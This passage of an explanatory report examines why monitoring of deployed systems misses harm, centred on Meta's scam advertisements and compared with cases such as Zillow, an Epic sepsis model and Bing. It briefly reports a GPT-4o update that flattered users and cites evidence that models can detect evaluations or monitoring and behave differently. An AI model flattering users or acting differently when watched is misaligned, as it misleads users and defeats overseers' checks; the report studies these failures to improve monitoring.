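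The calculation also assumes that Meta must either ban an advertiser or leave it alone. Meta could instead suspend the 100 advertisers until they proved who they were. A firm that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta a price of at least $20 per advertiser, or at least $2,000 for all 100. Some scammers would get through with forged or stolen documents, but the honest firms would have a way to resume advertising.

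Meta was more lenient with big spenders. According to Reuters, it blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" stayed active with more than 500 strikes. Uncertainty about whether those accounts were honest does not explain the difference well.

Many scams also fell outside Meta's rules. Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the rules. The others included offers of 80% off a designer brand and advertisements for fake concert tickets. Better scores would not remove such advertisements if Meta's rules allow them. The card networks' definition of fraud has a similar gap, because it excludes payments that people are tricked into making.

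### What a higher price does

Meta called the higher prices "penalty bids". The reports do not give the formula, but an invented example shows how penalty bids could work. Three scammers bid $10, $9 and $8 in separate auctions, each against an honest firm that bids $7. The winner pays just enough to beat the other bidder. With a 20% penalty, a scammer's bid of $10 counts as $8.

| Penalty | Scam advertisements shown | Paid by scammers | Total revenue |
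|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | $21.00 | $21.00 |
| 20% | 2 | $17.50 | $23.90 |
| 40% | 0 | $0 | $16.20 |

A small penalty removes one scam and raises revenue, because each of the two remaining scammers has to pay $8.75 to beat an honest bid of $7. A large penalty removes all three scams but costs the platform money. Stone's statement that revenue fell slightly suggests that Meta's penalty was more than a way to profit from suspected fraud. But some suspected scammers could still advertise. In 2024 Meta found that more than half of the advertisements from Beijing Tengze, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices, and charged the company more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with Beijing Tengze.

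Personalisation can cancel out the penalty for the people most at risk. Suppose the auction multiplies what an advertiser will pay per click by the chance that a particular person clicks. A scammer offers $5 a click, and an honest shop's advertisement is worth $0.10 each time it appears. Most people have a 1% chance of clicking on the scam, so it is worth $0.05 and loses. Someone who has clicked on similar scams has a 4% chance, which makes it worth $0.20. Even with a 40% penalty it is worth $0.12 and wins. (These figures are invented too.)

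Each click makes the system more likely to show that person a scam, which creates a feedback loop. A click is only a proxy for interest, as engagement was on Twitter, and it does not show whether the person would want the advertisement if they knew it was fraudulent.

The November report said that people who click on scam ads see more of them because the system chooses ads based on their interests, which could happen without Meta intending it. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, makes the broader allegation that Meta knowingly used personal data to help advertisers target vulnerable people.

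### A limit on lost revenue

The team that vetted suspicious advertisers was trying to reduce scams, with revenue as its guardrail metric. A faulty update to automated enforcement could block thousands of honest firms before anyone noticed, and a cap on lost revenue would stop it early. The manager in charge told staff that the limit counted "benign" advertisements blocked by mistake as well as scams.

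The limit treats a dollar from a scammer the same as a dollar from an honest firm. In this invented example, every advertiser spends $1,000.

| | Scammers blocked | Honest firms blocked | Total revenue lost | Honest revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 900 | 100 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Plan B | 100 | 300 | $400,000 | $300,000 |

A limit of $500,000 on total revenue rules out Plan A and allows Plan B, although Plan A is much more accurate. A limit of $200,000 on honest revenue allows Plan A and rules out Plan B. This second limit still protects the company from a faulty update, but staff must review a random sample of blocked advertisers to estimate how many were honest.

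According to the documents, scam advertisements with "higher legal risk" brought in $3.5 billion every six months. If the team had removed only these and made no mistakes, it could have removed less than 4% of them before losing $135 million in revenue. In practice it could have removed more, because another advertisement fills the empty space and brings in some revenue. If the replacement paid 80% as much, the team could have removed about 19%.

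It is unclear how strictly Meta applied the 0.15% limit. Reaching the 7.3% target meant cutting the share of revenue from banned advertisements by 2.8 percentage points, nearly 19 times the limit. Meta could have met both only if honest advertisements replaced most of the lost revenue or if other teams' work did not count towards the limit. The mismatch would also make sense if the 0.15% was a projection, as Stone described it.

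Staff also worried about revenue when the amount at stake was well below the formal limit. In May 2025, they proposed closing some Chinese accounts that ran $2.8 million of harmful advertisements a month, but first wanted to check that colleagues responsible for growth did not object. Over six months, those advertisements would come to about $17 million, an eighth of the reported limit. Stone said the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

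Meta's experience in China suggests that it could have done more against scams, because the share of banned advertisements seems to have depended heavily on its decisions. According to one of the December articles on the Pulitzer Prizes' website, a special team cut the share of Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and began accepting new advertising agencies again, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. An internal document linked a pause in the team's work to a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Stone replied that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had asked for more effort against scams everywhere, including China.

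### Fewer scams or fewer visible scams

Meta's Ad Library is a public, searchable database of advertisements on its platforms. In 2024 Meta's staff realised that Japanese regulators were using the library to judge how well the company dealt with scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. Eventually they found none for four days in a row. A prominent Japanese legislator said that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the identity checks that Meta had feared.

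Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta also removed the advertisements from its platforms. That is a fair point, since each deletion prevented some harm. He also argued that fewer scams in the library mean fewer on the platform. This is true, but the two numbers can fall by very different amounts, as an invented example shows.

| Scam advertisements | Found by regulators' searches | Not found | Total |
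|---|---|---|---|
| Before the clean-up | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| After the clean-up | 50 | 9,000 | 9,050 |

A regulator who repeats the searches sees a fall of 95%, while the total number of scam advertisements has fallen by less than 10%. The searches were a reasonable measure until Meta began targeting their results. Staff described the goal as making scams "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", which suggests that the effort was not aimed only at protecting users. Meta later used the method in other countries, including the United States, India and Brazil. It also made the library show only active advertisements by default, which hid earlier scams unless someone changed the setting.

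A regulator could get a better estimate by sampling advertisement views at random, without Meta's involvement. If 5% of 1,000 sampled views were of scams, the sampling error would typically be about 0.7 percentage points. Meta could not improve the result by cleaning up a list of keywords.

Meta's published results do not measure prevalence either. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads on Facebook* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The number removed can rise because enforcement improves or because scammers post more. The 92% is a share of the advertisements Meta removed, so it excludes the scams it missed. A platform that carried 100 scam advertisements, removed 46 before a report and 4 after one, and missed the other 50 would also have a rate of 92%.

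In November 2025 Stone also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. This is better evidence because it comes from people who saw the advertisements, but it also depends on their willingness to report, and people who get no response may stop reporting. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid reports of scam messages that users filed each week.

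### Taiwan's fines

Scams can also move to another country. In 2024 Taiwan ordered large platforms to verify all their advertisers. Meta's staff calculated that fines of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement would exceed the company's profits there, and Meta complied. Taiwan's digital ministry later reported a 96% fall in investment scam advertisements. In Meta's tests in markets that required verification, scam advertisements immediately fell by at most 29%. Taiwan had also introduced its own scanning system and a portal for public reports, which may explain part of the difference.

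But many scammers advertise in several countries. When Meta blocked them in Taiwan, its system showed their advertisements more often elsewhere. An internal document from March 2025 noted that the revenue had moved to other countries and that the harm would too. So even correct figures for Taiwan could overstate the worldwide benefit.

Staff concluded that verification had to be global to avoid this. They estimated that introducing it would cost about $2 billion and that Meta could lose up to 4.8% of its revenue as a result. Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta planned to announce a similar goal that year but cancelled. Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said that advertisers Meta considered verified now brought in 70% of its revenue.

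### Courts and regulators in 2026

American victims have had trouble suing Meta because of Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects internet companies from liability for what others post. Mondaq's *How To Survive A Section 230 Defense* compares two rulings that the same federal judge issued on 24 March 2026. The judge let one case continue, in which investors who had lost money alleged that Meta's AI tools had created some of the false text and images in the fraudulent advertisements. The other case was brought by financial professionals whose identities scammers had used. They complained mainly about how Meta selected and delivered the advertisements, and the judge dismissed their claims.

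The allegation about AI tools is plausible. When a Reuters reporter placed a test advertisement that asked people whether they wanted a 10% weekly return, Meta's software offered ten variations. One promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". The test advertisement reached more than 20,000 people.

Despite the investors' earlier success, the judge dismissed their case in June because federal securities law barred the claims (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, 2026). In August, Meta was again using Section 230 to seek dismissal of the financial professionals' lawsuit (Stanciuc, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, 2026).

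Public authorities have also sued Meta. The US Virgin Islands did so in December 2025, Santa Clara County in California in May 2026, and Rhode Island, the first state to sue, in October. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports Meta's response that the state's case was "unfounded" and ignored its work against scams. The lawsuits draw on the documents that Reuters reported, so they do not independently confirm them. Santa Clara also alleges that Meta can adjust the number of scams to meet revenue targets, according to Reuters' *California county sues Meta over scam ads*. The county made that claim "on information and belief", meaning it has yet to prove it. If the cases proceed, courts could order Meta to produce records showing how it applied the revenue limit.

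The European Commission conducted its own investigation and on 3 December 2026 announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, millions of deceptive advertisements appeared billions of times in the EU. The Commission also found that Meta had identified the risk in four successive annual reports, that the risk stayed much the same over that period, and that users lacked adequate tools for reporting scams. It wants Meta to verify advertisers, make it easy to report many scams at once, and share warning signs with banks, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană constată cu titlu preliminar că Meta a încălcat Actul privind*.

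Meta rejected the findings and can still contest them. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Associated Press' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* puts Meta's 2025 revenue at more than $200 billion, so the maximum fine would be over $12 billion. In the documents Reuters saw, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, much less than the $7 billion a year it earned from the riskiest scams. A fine near the maximum would exceed a year of that revenue, but the Commission may impose far less.

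## Why monitoring showed no problem: the cases compared

Long before outsiders heard about Meta's scam advertisements, its staff had estimated how many the company showed. In most of the other cases, the operator's figures looked normal or improved while the harm continued. The last column of the table gives the rough time from the first known harm until the operator acted or the public found out.

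| Case | What the operator measured | What those measures left out | How the harm came to light | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI search answers | Signs of a page's relevance and reputation | Whether the page was true | Outsiders planted false pages or looked for them | Unknown for the commercial cases |
| Zillow's home offers | Houses sold, average error of estimates | Errors on the houses Zillow bought | Losses on resale | Months |
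| Anthropic's AI shop | Prices, sales, discounts | Whether customers' claims were true | The shop lost money while its creators watched | Days to weeks |
| Instagram account recovery | Speed, ratings, completed recoveries | Who was asking | Unclear, but word had spread on Telegram | At least six weeks |
| Epic sepsis model | Agreement with billing records | Whether alerts came before doctors suspected sepsis | Nurses complained, and researchers checked patient records | Weeks for the extra alerts, at least two years for the poor accuracy |
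| Waymo in the blackout | Performance in smaller outages | Delays when hundreds of cars asked for help together | Cars blocked the streets | Hours |
| Impact Pro | Accuracy in predicting cost | How sick patients with the same score were | Researchers compared scores with medical records | At least four years |
| GPT-4o update | Clicks, return visits, test questions | Flattery | Users complained in public | About two days |
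| Meta's scam advertisements | Removals, user reports, revenue | How many scams remained (Meta kept its estimates private) | Journalists obtained internal documents | Up to four years |

The failures at Waymo and OpenAI were noticed quickly because anyone could see them. People in San Francisco saw stationary cars, and ChatGPT's users saw it praise silly ideas. The bias in Impact Pro took years to find because a patient who didn't get a place in a care programme had no way of knowing that a healthier person had got one.

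Typical delays may be longer than these, since the table can include only failures that somebody eventually discovered. Some operators did have warnings. Nurses at Michigan, testers at OpenAI and staff at Meta all noticed that something was wrong, but only the people in charge at Michigan promptly switched the system off.

### Opponents and missing answers

Some publishers, account thieves, scam advertisers and Wall Street Journal reporters tried to make a system fail. People selling homes to Zillow only had to accept an offer that was too high. Nobody set out to cause the failures at Waymo, OpenAI or the hospitals.

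Last month's failure rate is a reasonable guide to this month's if conditions stay the same and nobody is attacking the system. Under attack, the rate can jump as soon as a method spreads. An audit of Instagram recoveries could have correctly found no thefts in early April and still been no guide to the rate in May.

The cases also differ in whether the company ever learned the right answer. Instacart learned within hours whether an item was on the shelf, and Zillow learned within months what a house was worth. Meta could learn that a thief had taken an account if the owner complained, though even then it couldn't classify every login. Faster labels would have helped Zillow, but they wouldn't have helped Optum with Impact Pro, because insurers recorded what patients cost and didn't routinely record how much care they needed. Similarly, OpenAI recorded what users clicked but didn't routinely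 record whether GPT-4o's advice had helped them.

### Blind spots

Good service health can hide bad decisions. Meta's support assistant presumably answered thieves as quickly as it answered owners.

An average can hide failures in a small group. Suppose a system works for 95% of its users, and then its success rate among a group that makes up 2% of them falls from 95% to 45%. The overall rate drops by only one point, to 94%, which a manager could easily attribute to chance. Podqi's average failure rate for shopping advice hid a much higher rate for questions about regional shops and international delivery.

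Late ground truth is most dangerous when an operator is growing fast, as Zillow was in the summer of 2021.

A monitor that uses the same proxy as the model can't reveal a flaw in that proxy. OpenAI's A/B test had this weakness because it used thumbs-up clicks, and a check of Impact Pro's predictions against actual costs would have had it too. Such tests can still catch ordinary bugs, which may be why people trust them too much.

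Attackers can also learn what normal traffic looks like and copy it. Software that searches for unusual requests would have found little unusual at Instagram, where thieves made short, polite requests and disguised their locations. It might instead have flagged account owners who were travelling or had bought a new phone.

People who have a bad experience may leave without complaining, leaving the operator to survey only those who stayed. For example, if a company treats 100 of its 1,000 customers badly and 80 of them leave, a survey of the remaining 920 would find only 20 unhappy customers, or about 2%, although the company treated 10% badly. Such a survey would also miss callers who gave up on a support line.

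### Loans and selective labels

A bank finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan, so waiting longer doesn't reveal what the people it refused would have done. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because earlier decisions determine which cases get a label.

In the invented example below, a bank uses a model to decide on 1,000 applications. The two rows describe two possible worlds.

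| | Approved | Approved and defaulted | Refused | Refused, but would have defaulted | Share of all defaulters refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is good | 600 | 30 | 400 | 160 | 84% |
| The model is poor | 600 | 30 | 400 | 40 | 57% |

Whether the model is good or poor, the bank's records show 600 loans and a default rate of 5%, which looks healthy. If the model is poor, the bank has turned away 360 reliable borrowers to avoid 40 defaults, but it cannot tell this from its data.

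The problem gets worse if people made the earlier decisions using information they didn't record. Suppose 100 applicants look identical on paper. A loan officer who has met them approves the 50 who seem most dependable, and two of these, or 4%, default. Ten of the other 50 would have defaulted. A model trained on the bank's records predicts a 4% default rate for all 100 applicants, because the records include outcomes only for the 50 who were approved. If the bank replaces the officer with the model and approves everyone, 12% will default.

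The same gap affects groceries that Instacart hides from its app, advertisers that Meta bans and, less obviously, hospital patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

### The Bing bug

A bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave some users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the broken version appeared to advance both goals.

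People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again. They also clicked on more advertisements, because these had become more relevant compared with the ordinary results. Kohavi and colleagues liken this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money at first, but gradually loses customers.

To find a better metric, they split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

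A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The number of users can't be a result of an A/B test, because the experimenters decide how many people to put in each group. Queries per session are ambiguous, because more may mean people are struggling, and fewer may mean they found the answer or gave up. Kohavi and colleagues recommend increasing the remaining measure, sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often.

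In an invented example, the average user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, until a bug changes these figures to 9.8 and 2.25. Total queries rise from 20 to about 22, a gain of 10%, while sessions fall by 2%. A manager who tracks only total queries would see an improvement and miss the drop in sessions that would have prompted a search for the bug.

Sessions per user is still a proxy. It suits a search engine, where people usually want an answer and can easily switch to a competitor. But it would have been a poor safeguard against the GPT-4o update, since employees reported that the flattering version brought people back more often. A short experiment may also end before dissatisfied users change their habits.

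None of this is a reason to rely on intuition instead. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were supposed to improve.

### Why inputs alone don't reveal accuracy

An operator without labels can estimate a model's accuracy from the new inputs and the model's scores only by assuming something about what has changed. Suppose a program classifies every patient with a fever as having a bacterial infection, and every other patient as not having one. Last year 400 of 1,000 patients had a fever. This year 640 do, and no laboratory results have arrived.

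| Invented example, 1,000 patients | With a fever | Infected, with a fever | Infected, no fever | Program is wrong about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 400 | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| This year, if covariate shift | 640 | 320 | 30 | 350 |
| This year, if label shift | 640 | 560 | 140 | 220 |
| This year, if concept drift | 640 | 64 | 30 | 606 |

Under covariate shift, half of the feverish patients have a bacterial infection, as before. Under label shift, bacterial infection has become much more common, but 80% of infected patients have a fever, the same share as last year. In the last row, a new virus causes most of the fevers, so only a tenth of feverish patients have a bacterial infection.

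The program's error rate was 25% last year. It could now be 22%, 35% or 61%, and the inputs are the same in all three cases. A better calculation on the same data can't show which rate is correct. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows more generally that a method that estimates error correctly under covariate shift will be wrong under label shift, and the reverse. Someone who knows the hospital may still be able to tell which case applies. If a new virus is circulating, for instance, a doctor has good reason to suspect the last row.

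### How well the estimates work

Many current methods assume that the relation between inputs and answers hasn't changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one, importance weighting, which takes old cases with known answers and gives more weight to those that resemble today's. In the fever example, importance weighting would give an error rate of 35%, which is right only under covariate shift.

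Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. A model that is 90% sure of its answers on average should be right about 90% of the time, if its confidence is accurate. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so engineers first adjust the scores using labelled data. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjusted the scores separately for each class, since a model can be overconfident about common conditions and underconfident about rare ones. They also averaged several measures of confidence. They tested the method on photographs and medical images, with changes such as blurred pictures and different hospitals.

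| Average error of the estimate in classification tasks | Best earlier method | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 points | 3.1 points |
| AUC | 10.3 points | 8.1 points |
| Sensitivity | 19.4 points | 15.8 points |
| Precision | 27.3 points | 24.1 points |

An error of 3 points in accuracy could be good enough for many purposes, but accuracy is the least useful of these measures when the condition is rare. With an error of 24 points in precision, it would be impossible to tell a sepsis model with a precision of 12% from one with 36%. The errors might be smaller for a yes-or-no question, since the image tasks had up to 100 classes. Li and colleagues recommend confirming a precision estimate with a modest labelled sample if positive cases are very rare or their frequency has changed. They designed the method for changes in equipment and procedure, and warn that it works best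 if the patient population and the meaning of the labels stay the same.

An operator with a reliable alarm may not need an exact figure. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a model so that they can draw many slightly different versions of it, all consistent with the training data. They record how much these versions disagree with the main model on familiar cases. The method raises an alarm if the largest disagreement on new cases is unusually high compared with those on familiar cases.

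With samples of 50 cases from a setting where the model had got worse, the method detected the problem 99% of the time for tissue slides, 74% for ordinary photographs and 69% for heart disease patients. With ten cases, the detection rate for heart disease patients fell to 38%. The heart disease results also varied widely between runs. On data from a hospital whose model had barely deteriorated, the method raised few false alarms, an advantage over tests that react to any change in the inputs. The method's theoretical guarantees depend on assumptions about the kind of change, and versions that have all learned the same outdated rule may all give the same wrong answer.

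*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) tested that limit on 1.37 million loans from the lending platform Lending Club by altering the outcomes and leaving the inputs alone, which is pure concept drift. Four monitors, which tracked inputs, scores and two forms of uncertainty, showed no change. This was certain in advance because none of them uses outcomes, but it shows that monitoring can look normal while the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. The monitoring could also be too sensitive. Ordinary changes over 11 years pushed the combined alarm score to its maximum in the later periods, so an operator would have learned to ignore it.

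*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that estimates based on uncertainty can remain reliable if a shift is gradual, but not if the relation between inputs and answers changes abruptly. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) combines such estimates with requests for new labels. This seems the most sensible use of the estimates, because they can help an operator decide where to spend a limited budget for checking cases.

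*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) acknowledges that testing for concept drift requires labels collected after deployment. It suggests developing models to predict the missing labels, much as clinical trials sometimes use a blood test instead of measuring survival. The predicted labels would be another proxy that also needs checking.

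### What practitioners told NIST

The US standards agency NIST asked people who run these systems what makes monitoring difficult. Its March 2026 report, by Rao and colleagues, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The first workshop listed was for federal staff, the second was for invited outsiders, and the third, which was larger, was for members of NIST's AI consortium. The report gives total attendance as over 250, but the figures for the three workshops add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers by subject.

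| Category of monitoring | What it checks | A difficulty in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Good ground truth is often missing |
| Operational | Whether the service is reliable | Records are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Operators know little about who uses a system and why |
| Security | Whether attackers can exploit it | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
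| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and rules | Organisations do little to track violations of their terms of use |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it benefits people more widely | Incident reports can miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

Other problems affected every category. Participants said they lacked trusted standards, that companies had little incentive to share information about incidents, and that thorough monitoring was expensive. One described waiting months for approval of a study of real users, even though the study was exempt from the usual rules on human research.

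Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research, where security was more prominent. Researchers may be neglecting a problem that practitioners meet every day, or the difference may reflect who came to the workshops, since the participants weren't a random sample.

The report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how often each difficulty leads to harm, and Rao and colleagues didn't test any remedies. It would also have been unclear from their categories which team should handle the Instagram thefts. The thefts were a security failure, but the tool had also stopped doing what Meta intended, and someone responsible only for attacks on the model might have found nothing wrong.

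### Random audits

The most direct remedy is to pick past decisions at random and have a person investigate them thoroughly. This can still miss harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 cases and a true rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So an operator that finds no harm in 300 cases can only be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

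For a system that makes a million decisions a month, 1% is 10,000 harmful decisions a month. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the operator would have to review 3,000 cases without finding any harm. At 10 minutes each, the reviews would take 500 hours instead of 50. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful case, and if they miss half, the limit doubles.

Small groups need their own samples. If 2% of users belong to a group, a random sample of 300 will include about six of them, and finding no harm in those six cases is compatible with harm to as many as 39% of the group. Finding no harm in 150 cases from that group would lower the limit to about 2%.

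A much smaller audit can detect a common failure. In the invented Instagram example, thieves made 450 of the 9,650 successful recoveries each day. An auditor who checked 20 of these recoveries a day would have had about a 60% chance of finding a theft on the first day, and over 99% within a week. The auditor would only have needed to check whether the reset link had gone to an address on file.

Users also lose some privacy in an audit, since reviewers may have to read their messages or medical records. And an audit works only if the reviewer checks the right thing. A reviewer who compared Impact Pro's predictions with patients' bills would have approved nearly every prediction.

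### Holdout groups

A holdout group is a small, randomly chosen set of people or cases that an operator exempts from a new system, often for months. The operator can then compare this group with the rest over a longer period than a normal A/B test allows. Such a comparison might have shown whether the GPT-4o update helped people, if OpenAI had measured something other than clicks and visits.

A lender can get its missing labels much as Stripe does when it lets a few risky payments through. Suppose a bank would normally refuse 10,000 applicants a year but lends to 200 of them, chosen at random. If 25% default at a cost of $4,000 each, the bank loses $200,000. If the other 150 loans earn $600 each, it makes back $90,000. The bank has then spent a net $110,000 to learn the default rate among applicants it would normally refuse, to within about 3 percentage points (one standard error). A bank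 could replace these invented figures with its own. It should also consider the borrowers, because a default can do lasting damage to someone who couldn't afford the loan.

Withholding treatment for suspected sepsis would be unacceptable. But if a care programme has 100 places and 300 equally suitable patients, a lottery is a fair way to choose among them, and comparing those who get a place with those who don't shows whether the programme helps. In other settings, the main drawbacks of keeping a comparison group are maintaining an old version alongside the new one and denying some people a real improvement. Detecting rare harms also requires very large groups.

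### Planted tests

An operator can plant test cases whose correct answers it already knows. Meta could have created a test account and asked every hour for a reset link to be sent to an address that wasn't on file. Any link that arrived would have exposed the flaw the same day, at almost no cost. Podqi's prepared shopping questions and the test advertisement that a Reuters reporter placed with Meta worked similarly.

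Planted tests work even when labels are late or missing, but they find only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of, and they don't measure how often those failures happen. In a hospital, fictitious patients could take nurses away from real ones, so it is better to run the tests on a copy of the system.

Operators also have to keep the tests secret and change them. Rao and colleagues cite evidence that some models can detect evaluations. People can learn to satisfy a test too, as Meta's staff did when they cleaned up the results of searches regulators were likely to make.

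The same approach can check a metric. In an A/A test, both groups get the same version, so a measurement system that works properly should report a significant difference only about 5% of the time. Kohavi and colleagues call these tests their most useful tool for finding problems and recommend running them continuously. An A/A test wouldn't have exposed the trouble with queries per user, which Bing was counting correctly. Bing found out by accident that the metric could improve when the service got worse. To check for this deliberately, a company could give a few users a version that it knows to be worse. If the main metric improves, the company should stop using it to judge releases. Because the people in the test get a worse service, a company should keep it small and brief, and never run it where a mistake could injure someone.

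### Counter-metrics

Guardrail metrics are also called counter-metrics. A support line, for example, can pair its containment rate with the share of callers who contact the company again within a week.

Tracking another metric usually takes little effort, but each one adds false alarms. If a team watches 20 independent counter-metrics at the 5% significance level, a harmless change has a 64% chance of triggering at least one. Setting a stricter level for each reduces false alarms but makes real harm easier to miss. Which metrics a team chooses matters more than how many it tracks, since a badly chosen guardrail, such as Meta's limit on lost revenue, can allow the harm to continue.

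### Complaints and incident reports

Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, as they did at Michigan and OpenAI. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many people were harmed. Rao and colleagues note that users may not report a problem if it takes too much effort or if they don't know they can. A workshop participant added that most people ignore automatic surveys, and that those who answer tend to be unhappy.

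Reading complaints takes staff. In 2023, users sent Meta roughly 100,000 valid reports of scam messages each week. Spending five minutes on each would have required about 210 people working 40 hours a week, a small expense for a company that earned billions of dollars a year from scam advertisements alone. Operators should also accept reports from people who aren't customers, such as the emergency dispatchers who spent hours on hold with Waymo.

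Companies that use similar systems would benefit from sharing incidents with each other, but they have reasons not to, including the risk of lawsuits and the need to protect trade secrets. Even a perfect reporting system would probably have missed the problem with Impact Pro, because the patients it disadvantaged didn't know they had anything to report.

### Authority to stop a release

A warning helps only if someone can act on it. One participant in NIST's workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Michigan's hospital committee had the power to turn off the sepsis alerts, whereas Meta's staff had to work within a limit on lost revenue.

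If safety staff can halt a release, some good releases will be late. Suppose a delay costs a company $1 million and a harmful release costs $10 million, counting the harm to users. Stopping is worthwhile if more than one warning in ten is correct. If the company counts only its own losses and puts them at $2 million, it will stop only when it thinks a warning is more likely right than wrong. The person who decides should therefore not depend on the release for a bonus or a growth target, and should have to record the reasons for going ahead. Recording what happened after each warning would also help the company judge the next one.
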